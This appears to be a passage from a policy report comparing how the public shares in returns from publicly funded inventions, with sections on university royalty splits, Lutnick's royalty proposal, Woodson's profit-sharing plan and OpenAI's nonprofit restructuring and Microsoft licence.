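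Oxford had no experience of running large trials or making billions of doses, and the Gates Foundation, a major funder of vaccines, had urged it to find an experienced partner. But the economic case for exclusivity was weaker than usual, because governments were paying for much of the development and ordering doses in advance. This removed most of the risk that exclusive rights normally compensate companies for taking. Samuel Cross and colleagues estimated in *BMJ Global Health* in 2021 that public and charitable sources had provided at least 97 percent of the identifiable funding for Oxford's research on the vaccine technology.

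Oxford did get terms on price, and few exclusive licences on a medical product have done as much for access. AstraZeneca promised to make no profit during the pandemic and never to profit in low- and middle-income countries. It also licensed other manufacturers, including the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. By early 2022 AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied more than 2.5 billion doses, mostly to low- and middle-income countries, at a few dollars each.

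South Africa paid the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, more than twice the European Union's price of about $2. When India restricted exports in the spring of 2021, many African countries lost most of their expected supply. The *Financial Times* reported that a supply agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer let AstraZeneca judge when the pandemic was over. Oxford's original offer would have left that judgment to the WHO. AstraZeneca began taking modest profits on new orders in November 2021, eighteen months before the WHO ended the global emergency.

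An open licence might not have got the vaccine to more people, because manufacturers would still have needed Oxford's cells, know-how and help setting up production. Oxford could have given AstraZeneca a non-exclusive licence and the same help, but nobody knows whether the company would then have agreed to a no-profit price.

### The NIH's access plans

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the NIH adopted a policy for companies that license inventions from its own laboratories for use in a drug, vaccine or medical device. Before they have a product to sell, these companies must submit a plan for helping patients get it. They can choose among several methods, such as keeping the US price in line with prices in other rich countries or letting generic companies supply poorer ones.

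The policy avoids one weakness of the 1989 clause, because officials do not have to decide whether a price is reasonable. But a company can meet the requirement with a plan that doesn't mention price. Like the old clause, the policy does not cover the much larger number of inventions that universities make with NIH grants.

The NIH set 1 June 2025 as the starting date for its access-plan policy, which left the new administration to carry it out. Medicines usually take years to go from licence to pharmacy, so no access plan has yet had time to affect what patients pay.

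## Who has earned money from publicly funded inventions?

Price conditions help the public by making products cheaper. The public could also take a share of the income, but under the Bayh-Dole Act almost none of it reaches taxpayers directly. Palmer reports that by 2025 universities owned about 60 percent of new patents on federally supported inventions and the government about 9 percent. Universities and their inventors divide the royalties, and the company that sells the product keeps the profit.

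### How a university divides a royalty

The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) patents and licenses inventions for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Under the policy WARF introduced on 1 July 2026, inventors receive 20 percent of licensing income before costs are deducted. The inventor's laboratory, department and dean's office get 5 percent each, which they must spend on research. WARF keeps the other 65 percent and has to pay for patents and staff. It also makes large grants to the university, partly from investments it began building with patent income in the 1920s.

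Stanford has traditionally worked from net income instead. It takes 15 percent for its licensing office, subtracts the legal costs of the patent and divides the rest equally among the inventor, the department and the school. If a patent cost $100,000 to obtain and earned $1 million, a Stanford inventor would receive $250,000 and a Wisconsin inventor $200,000. If it earned only $100,000, the Stanford inventor would get nothing, because the costs would use up the income, but the Wisconsin inventor would get $20,000.

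### Most patents earn very little

Few licences earn as much as the one in this example. *Taxing University Royalties Would Deliver Few Benefits, but Great Harms* (2025) reports that a 2023 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that only four of the university's 605 royalty-earning licences brought in more than $1 million. The paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes a government share of royalties.

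The income is just as uneven between universities. Walter Valdivia of the Brookings Institution found in 2013 that eight universities had collected half of all licensing income the year before, and that 16 had collected nearly three-quarters. Over the previous two decades, an average of 87 percent of technology transfer offices had not earned enough to cover their costs. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the offices, acknowledges in *A University Patent Royalty Tax Would Sabotage America's Innovation Engine* (2025) that most of them run at a loss.

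National income also varies widely from year to year. ITIF puts it at $3.6 billion in 2023 and about $2.7 billion in 2024, a fall of 23 percent. It probably fell so much because one-time payments and a few successful drugs make up a large share of the total.

Most universities therefore lose money on licensing their inventions and fund it as a service, as they do a library. Some still hope for a rare success, which may affect the inventions their staff pursue. But a university that keeps licensing despite losing money every year must value something other than the royalties, such as keeping inventive staff or seeing their work used.

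### Stanford's Google shares

Larry Page developed PageRank, which ranks web pages by the number and importance of the links to them, as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1990s. A National Science Foundation (NSF) grant of about $4.5 million for research on digital libraries helped fund the work. Stanford patented the method and licensed it exclusively to Google, which Page founded with Sergey Brin in 1998. The university received about 1.8 million shares as part of the payment.

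Stanford had sold the shares by 2005 for about $336 million, roughly 75 times the whole grant. That was about 1.5 percent of Google's value when it first sold shares to the public in 2004, which was about $23 billion. If Stanford had kept its shares, they would have been worth about $18 billion in September 2025, when the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, passed $3 trillion.

Most of that value came from what Google did after it had the licence, when it hired thousands of engineers, built data centres and invented a very profitable way to sell advertisements. Stanford could not have known in 1998 which of its start-ups would succeed, and a university that keeps every share will lose money on most of them. But the NSF also took a risk on the research, and it received no shares or royalties.

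The money from the drug Xtandi was split in a similar way. In 2016 the University of California, Los Angeles, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the inventors sold their royalty rights for $1.14 billion, of which the university received $520 million. A few months later Pfizer paid about $14 billion for Medivation, the company that had licensed the drug. The federal agencies that had funded the research got no part of either payment.

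### What comes back to taxpayers

The government gets its free licence and tax on the profits and wages that the inventions generate. People also get better products and some new jobs. The engineer Eric Fossum gives his own invention as an example in *I helped invent the smartphone camera* (2026). He led the development of the camera-on-a-chip at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the 1990s. The California Institute of Technology, which runs the laboratory, owned the patents and gave an exclusive licence to a company that Fossum co-founded. Fossum writes that manufacturers now make about seven billion of these sensors a year for phones, cars and laptops.

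The economist Mariana Mazzucato thinks this return is too small. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she argued that the public bears much of the risk of innovation while private companies keep most of the reward. The iPhone, for example, relied on the internet, satellite positioning and touch screens, which public money had helped to develop. She also compared two federal energy loans. The government lost most of a $535 million loan guarantee when the solar company Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. It had also lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla, which repaid the loan in 2013 while its share price was rising fast. The government had arranged to receive Tesla shares only if the company failed to repay, so it earned no more than interest to offset the Solyndra loss.

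The usual reply is that taxes already give the public its share, without anyone having to trace which research led to which product. Alphabet recorded about $20 billion in income taxes worldwide for 2024. IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* (2026), a commentary against royalty sharing, estimates that university licensing adds about $40 billion a year to the US economy and so produces more than $6 billion in federal tax.

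Even if that estimate is right, $6 billion is less than a tenth of the $64.7 billion the federal government spent on university research in fiscal year 2024. The estimate probably also overstates the gain, because some of the same workers and investors would have paid tax on other business. But most of this research was never meant to produce licences, and tax estimates of this kind don't count benefits such as trained scientists and published knowledge.

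Mazzucato answers that large technology companies are good at avoiding tax, citing Apple as one example. A simpler problem with the tax argument is that a company pays the same tax rate whether it built on public research or paid for all its own. Taxes also repay the public for roads, courts and schools, so they don't settle whether a company that received an exclusive right to a publicly funded invention owes something more.

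ITIF asks what return the government gets from funding roads or national parks. But anyone can drive on a road, while an exclusive licence lets one company keep others out. Alfonso Chan and Kathleen Tierney, lawyers who see merit in royalty sharing, prefer a comparison with oil and gas. In *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (2026), they write that the government routinely lets private operators extract resources from public land and collects royalties on what they produce. This comparison is closer in that the operator gets an exclusive right, but an oil company usually has much better evidence that its lease is valuable than a company has for an early-stage invention.

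### The repayment clause that Congress dropped

The recoupment clause that Congress dropped in 1980 would have given taxpayers a more direct return. It addressed the complaint that the law would give away public property. In the bill that the Senate approved, the clause applied only to inventions that earned more than certain amounts, which few would ever have reached.

Opponents of royalty sharing often mention that Congress dropped the clause, but they give different reasons for the decision. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025) says federal agencies asked Congress to remove the clause because it would discourage companies from licensing. ITIF says the agencies told Senators Bayh and Dole that the likely income did not justify the expense of collecting it. If repayment would discourage licensing, it is a bad idea at any scale. If it was only too expensive to administer, a clause limited to the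 very largest successes might be worth having, particularly now that a single drug can earn billions of dollars a year.

Repayment would still be hard to administer. A university laboratory may combine several federal grants with money from a charity and a company, and one discovery may depend on all of them. Officials would have to decide how much public money went into each invention before they could say how much its owner should repay.

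### Lutnick's call for half

In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick revived the idea in a much stronger form, telling Axios that the government should receive half of what universities earn from patents on federally funded research. He wanted to start with a few universities and then reach a "master deal" for all of them, Zhang reported. Lutnick said that with this money "our social security system will be paid for" and the country would no longer run $2 trillion deficits.

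The actual income is far too small for that. Half of the $2.7 billion that universities earned in 2024 is $1.35 billion, which would have paid for about eight hours of Social Security, the federal pension programme, at that year's spending of about $4.11 billion a day. ITIF, using the same figures, overstated this as barely half a day. The money would have reduced a $2 trillion deficit by less than 0.1 percent.

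Even $1.35 billion is probably too high, because not all of the income comes from federally funded inventions. The federal government paid for 55 percent of university research in 2024. If the same proportion of licensing income came from federal research, the government's half would be about $740 million, or just over four hours of Social Security spending. Lutnick also compared the arrangement to fully funding a private business, but a university's royalty is usually a few percent of a product's sales, and his plan would not take any of the much larger profits of the company that sells it.

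The plan could still hurt universities. If a Wisconsin invention earned $1 million, the government would take $500,000. If inventors and the university kept their present 35 percent, WARF would be left with $150,000 instead of $650,000, and would have to pay for the patent out of that. According to a commentary on IPWatchdog, Republican-leaning states would suffer most, because universities in the American heartland are the least likely to have money to spare for licensing. This is a good reason to exempt small amounts of income, which would cost the government little because a few universities earn most of the money.

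*Universities, Patents, and the Future of U.S. Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that companies would also invest less if the government took a share of university royalties, and cites the low licensing rate for government-owned patents before 1980. This part of the argument is weak, because the old licensing figures were poor evidence about university inventions, and a company that pays the same royalty has the same profit however the university and the government divide that royalty. Companies would have a reason to invest less only if universities charged higher fees to make up the loss, a possibility that ITIF raises.

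Critics also say that the government would lose more in tax than it gained in royalties. On their own figures, it would collect $1.35 billion in royalties on top of $6 billion in tax, so it would end up with less than the original $6 billion only if licensing and the business that depends on it fell by more than about 18 percent. Nobody knows how large the fall would be. Norway's experience suggests that it could be large if the inventors' share were cut, which is a strong reason to leave that share alone.

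### What has become of the proposal

On 24 September 2025 NIST, the standards agency in Lutnick's department, invited applications for research funding and stated that recipients might have to pay royalties or otherwise share revenue with the department, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2025). By January 2026 Lutnick was urging the White House to turn the half share into an executive order, according to IPWatchdog's commentary.

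The next month Lutnick dropped a separate plan to charge all patent holders a percentage of the value of their patents. He told a Senate hearing that nobody could reasonably put a value on each patent, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Tells Coons He Will Not 'Harm Innovation' With Patent Tax Proposal* (2026). His promise to drop the plan did not cover university royalties, which are easier to measure because somebody has already paid them.

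In late 2025 the royalty plan had no backing in legislation, according to Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn*, and the Act still gives the government no royalties. Chan and Tierney think agencies could add a revenue share to new grants without waiting for Congress. *Physics Today* wrote that such a policy would seemingly violate the Act. The Act requires universities to spend their royalties on expenses, inventors, research and education, and a payment to the Commerce Department does not fit easily into any of these. Agencies would have more freedom under "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that the Act does not cover.

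According to Fossum, by September 2026 several agencies were considering changes to their grant and patent rules, and one had proposed a larger role for itself in licensing. The NSF was also revising its grant guide. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Bayh Dole Coalition Comments on NSF PAPPG Proposed Revisions* (2026) objects that the new wording could let a single grants officer restrict a university's ownership of its inventions, but it does not mention a royalty share.

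Chan and Tierney suggest that universities could instead choose to share royalties in return for help with patent lawsuits, which are expensive. In another kind of voluntary deal, New York City awarded New York University $29.2 million in October 2026 towards a quantum technology laboratory, to which the university is adding $255 million. Custer (2026), in *Revenue Shares and a Seat at the Table*, describes the city's model as including a share of revenue and a say in decisions. The city could ask for these terms because it had not yet paid.

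### Woodson's plan for sharing profits

In *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* (2026), an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Thomas Woodson, who studies innovation policy, proposes collecting the public's share only from successful companies. A company would pay nothing until it had recovered its initial spending on patents, legal work and development. It would then pay the government perhaps 5 to 10 percent of its profits until it had repaid some multiple of the original grant. If its sales passed a high threshold, for example $500 million a year, it would pay about 20 percent of its profits. All payments would stop when the original patents expired.

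Suppose a $5 million grant leads to a new battery, and a start-up spends $50 million developing it. The government charges 10 percent of profits until it has collected $15 million, three times the grant. The patent expires after seven years of sales.

| Year | Sales | Profit | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40m | $10m | None, because the company is recovering its $50m |
| 2 | $100m | $40m | None, but the company has now recovered its $50m |
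| 3 | $200m | $60m | $6m (10%) |
| 4 | $300m | $90m | $9m (10%), which completes the $15m |
| 5 | $400m | $120m | None, because sales are below $500m |
| 6 | $600m | $200m | $40m (20%) |
| 7 | $800m | $250m | $50m (20%) |

The government receives $105 million, or about 14 percent of the $770 million profit. If the start-up also paid its university a royalty of 3 percent of sales, the government would receive about $37 million under Lutnick's plan. But if the battery failed after two years, the company would owe nothing under Woodson's plan, while the university would still owe about $2 million under Lutnick's.

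The threshold would also give the company a strong reason to delay some orders until January, because it would have owed nothing if sales in year 6 had been $499 million. Charging 20 percent only on the profit from sales above $500 million would remove most of this problem, as tax brackets do for income.

Failed projects are a more serious difficulty. The hypothetical medicine cost $50 million to develop but had to earn $500 million from a success to break even, and Woodson would let the company recover only the $50 million before payments began. If the medicine would earn exactly $500 million, a 20 percent share of everything above $50 million would cost investors $90 million, so they would not invest. Under the repayment stage alone, they would owe at most $15 million, which lowers the project's expected value by only $1.5 million. The plan should therefore do little harm to ordinary projects,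 as long as the 20 percent share applies only to very large successes.

Woodson names PageRank as an invention whose profits the public should have shared. Google's sales passed $500 million in 2003, and it earned roughly $125 billion in profit between then and the end of 2017, just before the first PageRank patent expired. A 20 percent share of that profit would have been about $25 billion. That is about 75 times what Stanford received, but less than half of one year's federal spending on university research. Divided among all Americans, it would have come to about $5 per person per year. Much of the profit also came from products such as YouTube and Android, which owed little to the patent, and Google would have had a strong incentive to point this out.

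Joseph Allen, the Bayh-Dole Coalition's executive director, rejects this general approach. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) writes that some people now want to manage federal research like a government-run venture fund, which he calls a "profoundly bad idea". That only partly describes Woodson's plan, under which the government would own no shares and would not choose companies. But Woodson does cite state investment funds abroad, including Singapore's Temasek, as models for the United States to learn from.

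Allen's coalition argues that taxpayers gain most when as many discoveries as possible reach the market, and that revenue sharing would deter companies from licensing them. How much Woodson's plan would deter companies depends mainly on the threshold and on how reliably the government keeps to it. Fossum stresses that investors need stable rules for the many years it takes to develop a product, and a future Congress short of money could lower the threshold after they had invested.

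A venture fund also chooses projects for their likely profits, and a research agency would have some reason to do the same if its budget depended on the payments. Woodson would put the money in a "science dividend fund", which could support basic research, help smaller institutions or pay taxpayers directly. An agency would have less reason to favor profitable research if the payments went to taxpayers.

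## How did OpenAI's nonprofit research come to be owned largely by investors?

OpenAI adopted a more drastic version of Woodson's idea in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a nonprofit. It dropped the arrangement in October 2025, while still losing billions of dollars a year.

### The promises of 2015

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The founders said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, which is more than the Bayh-Dole Act requires of universities.

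Charity law required the nonprofit to use its donations for its stated purpose. The public contributed indirectly through the nonprofit's tax exemption. Donors pledged $1 billion but had given only about $133 million by 2021. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses. Google DeepMind, its main rival, spent about $442 million in total that year.

The founders agreed that they needed more money but disagreed about who should control a company that could raise it. Musk left the board in 2018. That year OpenAI also published a Charter, in which it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, and to start helping that project.

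### The capped company of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could collect up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes Brockman as writing that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

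The nonprofit gave up most of the profits below the caps in exchange for capital. On paper, its board still ran the company, most directors could hold no financial stake, and the mission took priority over profit. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion by 2022, and announced $10 billion more in January 2023. It received a capped share of the profits and a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products, and OpenAI agreed to run its systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The licence covered everything OpenAI built on the way to AGI, the nonprofit's goal, but not AGI itself.

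OpenAI also became less open in these years. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model, citing the risk of misuse. It never published the weights of GPT-3, the successor it licensed to Microsoft in 2020.

### The board's power in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that his company had the rights and the people to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

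The nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and did so. But the staff were free to leave, and a company willing to hire them already had a licence to the technology. In those conditions, formal control of an AI laboratory may give much less power than it appears to.

### The plan that OpenAI abandoned

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation and run itself. The nonprofit would hold some of the company's stock and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

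In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion. That was 19 percent of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9 percent of the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking in a new funding round.

Former employees, charities and law professors asked the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, to stop the plan. The attorneys general could go to court over it because they supervise charities in their states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but confirmed that it would remove the profit caps.

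### What changed hands on 28 October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the stock, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. New share issues have since reduced the Foundation's holding to about 22.5 percent and Microsoft's to about 23.3 percent.

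The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. The warrant takes effect if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not published the number of shares.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, compares this outcome with the earlier structures. The table lists the main differences.

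| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's share of the stock | About 2% (reported in 2023) | About 9–19% (estimated from press reports) | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | Divided among all shareholders | Divided among all shareholders |
| Nonprofit's control | It managed the company | Only its votes as a minority shareholder | It appoints the directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
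| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, balance on the rest |

The rise from $30 billion to $130 billion overstates what the negotiations achieved, because part of it came from OpenAI's higher valuation. At the $500 billion valuation OpenAI reached in October 2025, a stake of 9 to 19 percent would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion. The rest of the increase came from the larger percentage.

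### When the old claim would have been worth more

The Foundation gave up a claim that paid almost nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, and received a fixed share of whatever the company earns. Under the old rules, if the caps had taken effect after $1 trillion in total payouts, the nonprofit would have received about 2 percent of the first trillion and everything after it. The new claim is 26 percent throughout, leaving aside the warrant and later dilution.

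| Total profit paid out over time | Old claim | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | $340 billion | $340 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new claim is worth more than the old one only if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.32 trillion. Above that value, the warrant narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Obsolete cites a report in *The Information* that the Foundation might get shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion. If those shares were worth $500 billion, the new claim in the last row would be $1.8 trillion, less than half of the old one.

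Most of the old claim's value lay in large payouts that probably would not happen. If OpenAI would eventually pay out either $500 billion or $5 trillion, the old claim would be worth more on average than the new stake, even with that warrant, as long as the larger payout had more than about a 5 percent chance.

The $1 trillion figure is an assumption, because OpenAI has never published full details of its caps. Every new investor with a capped return raised the total that investors could collect before the nonprofit received the excess. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would also rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would multiply them by about six in a decade. If the caps had taken effect at $5 trillion instead, the nonprofit's old claim would have been better only if total profits exceeded about $6.6 trillion.

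The assumptions that the economist Anton Korinek used to estimate the possible value of AGI would imply that OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, nearly all of which would have gone to the nonprofit under the old caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, calls it "deeply silly" to value the company that way, but argues that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies above $1 trillion. He thinks a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half of the stock.

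Stock has advantages for a charity. The Foundation can sell some of it to pay for grants now, whereas the old claim might have paid nothing for decades. A later board could also have bargained the old claim away on worse terms. The exchange was therefore not obviously bad in every plausible future, but it gave up most of the public's gain in the case the caps were written for, where returns far exceed them.

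### Was there another way to raise the money?

OpenAI argued in December 2024 that it had to restructure to raise enough capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded. According to the publication Obsolete, OpenAI later told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to invest in recent rounds because the nonprofit controlled the company.

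Investors had asked for the restructuring. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round, half of which depended on it. Investors in the 2024 round could also ask for their money back if the restructuring did not happen. Together these conditions put $26.6 billion at risk.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, was not convinced. He argued that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain" OpenAI's fundraising, and that the change was really meant to escape the nonprofit's mandate. The arithmetic supports his point about the cap. An investor who bought in at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion would have reached a 100-fold cap only when the stake implied a company worth $15.7 trillion, and no company had then been worth even $5 trillion. But later investors had lower caps, and a tenfold cap would have applied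 at $1.57 trillion, which a successful AI company could well reach.

The caps would apply only if OpenAI were extremely successful, and Obsolete suggests that investors fought to remove them because they had begun to take that possibility seriously. If so, the caps had also become more valuable to the nonprofit.

Investors may be willing to accept less than they ask for. A university faces the same uncertainty when a company insists on full exclusivity. OpenAI never publicly tested a compromise, such as keeping the caps for existing investors and selling ordinary shares to new ones. It later raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, which suggests that the new structure suits investors, but the valuation may also reflect its revenue, which had grown several times over.

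### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted 20 requirements. California's, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions so that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, according to Fortune. The main conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in Not For Private Gain's statement, are these:

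- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' profits.
- A Safety and Security Committee belonging to the nonprofit can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. By October 2026, at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be outside that board.
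- Senior executives must meet the attorneys general's staff at least every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must do so twice a year. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.
- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any transaction that would reduce the nonprofit's rights, change who controls the company or alter its mission. The attorneys general may hire experts to review it at OpenAI's expense.

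OpenAI also promised to stay in California, which keeps it under that state's supervision.

These terms are much more specific than the usual duties of a public benefit corporation. Delaware does not normally require such a company to report to the public. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission.

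Its main doubt is about who will use the nonprofit's powers. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that these directors largely defer to Altman. As Foundation directors they must serve humanity, but as company directors they must also weigh shareholders' interests on most questions. OpenAI says the overlap prevents fragmented governance, but it also means that the directors usually supervise themselves.

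The nonprofit Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Such a vote is hard to organise while the Foundation holds more than a fifth of the stock, but it would become easier if the Foundation sold shares or new issues diluted its stake further.

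The safety rule also depends on what counts as a safety matter. Lobbying against a safety law, for instance, might count as an ordinary business decision, in which directors may weigh profit. A document from September 2024 that defines the committee's powers is not public. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant, which pays only if the company grows very quickly, gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution.

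Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the outcome, calling it "impermissible" to subordinate the nonprofit to the for-profit company. It had argued since 2024 that OpenAI should hand over the full value of the charity's assets to an independent foundation if OpenAI wanted to operate as a business. California required something similar in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company and two new health foundations received more than $3 billion.

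### Musk v. Altman

Musk also tried to hold OpenAI to its mission. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, which means failing to use charitable assets for the purpose they were given for. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Musk argued that his co-founders had used the $38 million he donated to build a private business.

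Musk also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also said that Musk was trying to damage a competitor to xAI, the AI company he had founded.

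The three-week trial was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. Claims for breach of charitable trust had a three-year limit, so he generally had to show that the breach happened, or that he could first have known of it, after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's large investment in 2023.

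On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust or, if they did, whether they breached it.

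Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality", and Molo said the evidence of a breach was strong. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Federal appeals often take more than a year, so a ruling before 2027 is unlikely. Even if Musk won, there would probably be another trial before any money or shares changed hands.

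### Who can enforce a public mission?

A time limit on legal challenges is a particular problem when a mission changes in stages. In 2019 a donor could see that OpenAI had created a for-profit company, but the caps and the nonprofit's control were still in place, and a court might have found little harm. By the time the caps were removed in 2025, the limit for challenging the first step had long passed. Delay also helped the owners of the Xtandi patents.

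There are now few ways to challenge OpenAI. It is meant to benefit all of humanity, but people cannot sue simply because they are its intended beneficiaries. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents them. Shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its purpose, but while the company is private, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of it. For OpenAI, that stake was worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation.

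A stock market listing would lower the threshold for suing to $2 million of stock. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without setting a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and Altman has since said it will not happen before 2027. But people who buy shares for the return have little reason to sue the company for focusing too much on profit.

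That leaves the Foundation's own directors and two elected attorneys general, who can go to court if OpenAI breaks its agreements or if the directors neglect their duty to the mission. As with federal agencies that hold march-in rights, other people can petition the attorneys general but can't make them act. The attorneys general achieved more than any agency has with march-in, probably because OpenAI needed their consent to close the deal. They now have to rely on 21 days' notice and the threat of a lawsuit, and they will need staff who understand the technology well enough to know when to act.

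### Microsoft's licence

The closest AI counterpart to an exclusive university licence is Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. Like a university's licensee, Microsoft invested while the commercial value was uncertain and received rights its competitors could not buy. The terms have loosened as OpenAI has grown. The table compares the October 2025 agreement with the amended one that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026.

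| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive in part, until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted | Allowed for all products, though they normally appear on Azure first |
| Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft | About 20% of revenue until an expert panel verified AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
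| Payments from Microsoft to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

PPC Land reports that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other cloud providers and technology partners. The timing fits the economic case for exclusivity, which is strongest before anyone knows whether a product will sell. But no term in the licence automatically reduced Microsoft's rights once that risk had passed. The two companies renegotiated because both wanted changes, and they could have agreed to extend the exclusivity instead.

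University licences are subject to rights the government keeps, such as march-in. Microsoft's licence had one comparable term, which excluded AGI and so let the nonprofit keep the most powerful technology off the market if that seemed best for humanity. OpenAI gave this up in October 2025, when it extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. The nonprofit can still stop a release on safety grounds, but it can no longer reserve control of AGI for itself.

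The payments also run in the opposite direction from a university's. Stanford granted Google a licence and received shares, whereas OpenAI gave Microsoft both a licence and shares, and pays it part of its revenue. This makes sense because Microsoft supplied most of the early capital and computing power, and OpenAI, unlike a university, sells the product itself.

Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of its total revenue (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Most of this was probably payment for computing, since a 20 percent share of OpenAI's 2026 revenue of about $50 billion would come to roughly $2.5 billion a quarter.

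## How far does the comparison with university patents hold?

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a university that takes federal money for research agrees to give the government a free licence to any resulting invention, along with march-in rights and a preference for American manufacture. Investors have paid for most frontier models, and Microsoft got its licence to OpenAI's by investing in the company. The developer of a privately funded model signs no such agreement, so the government has no rights in the model unless it buys some or Congress passes a law.

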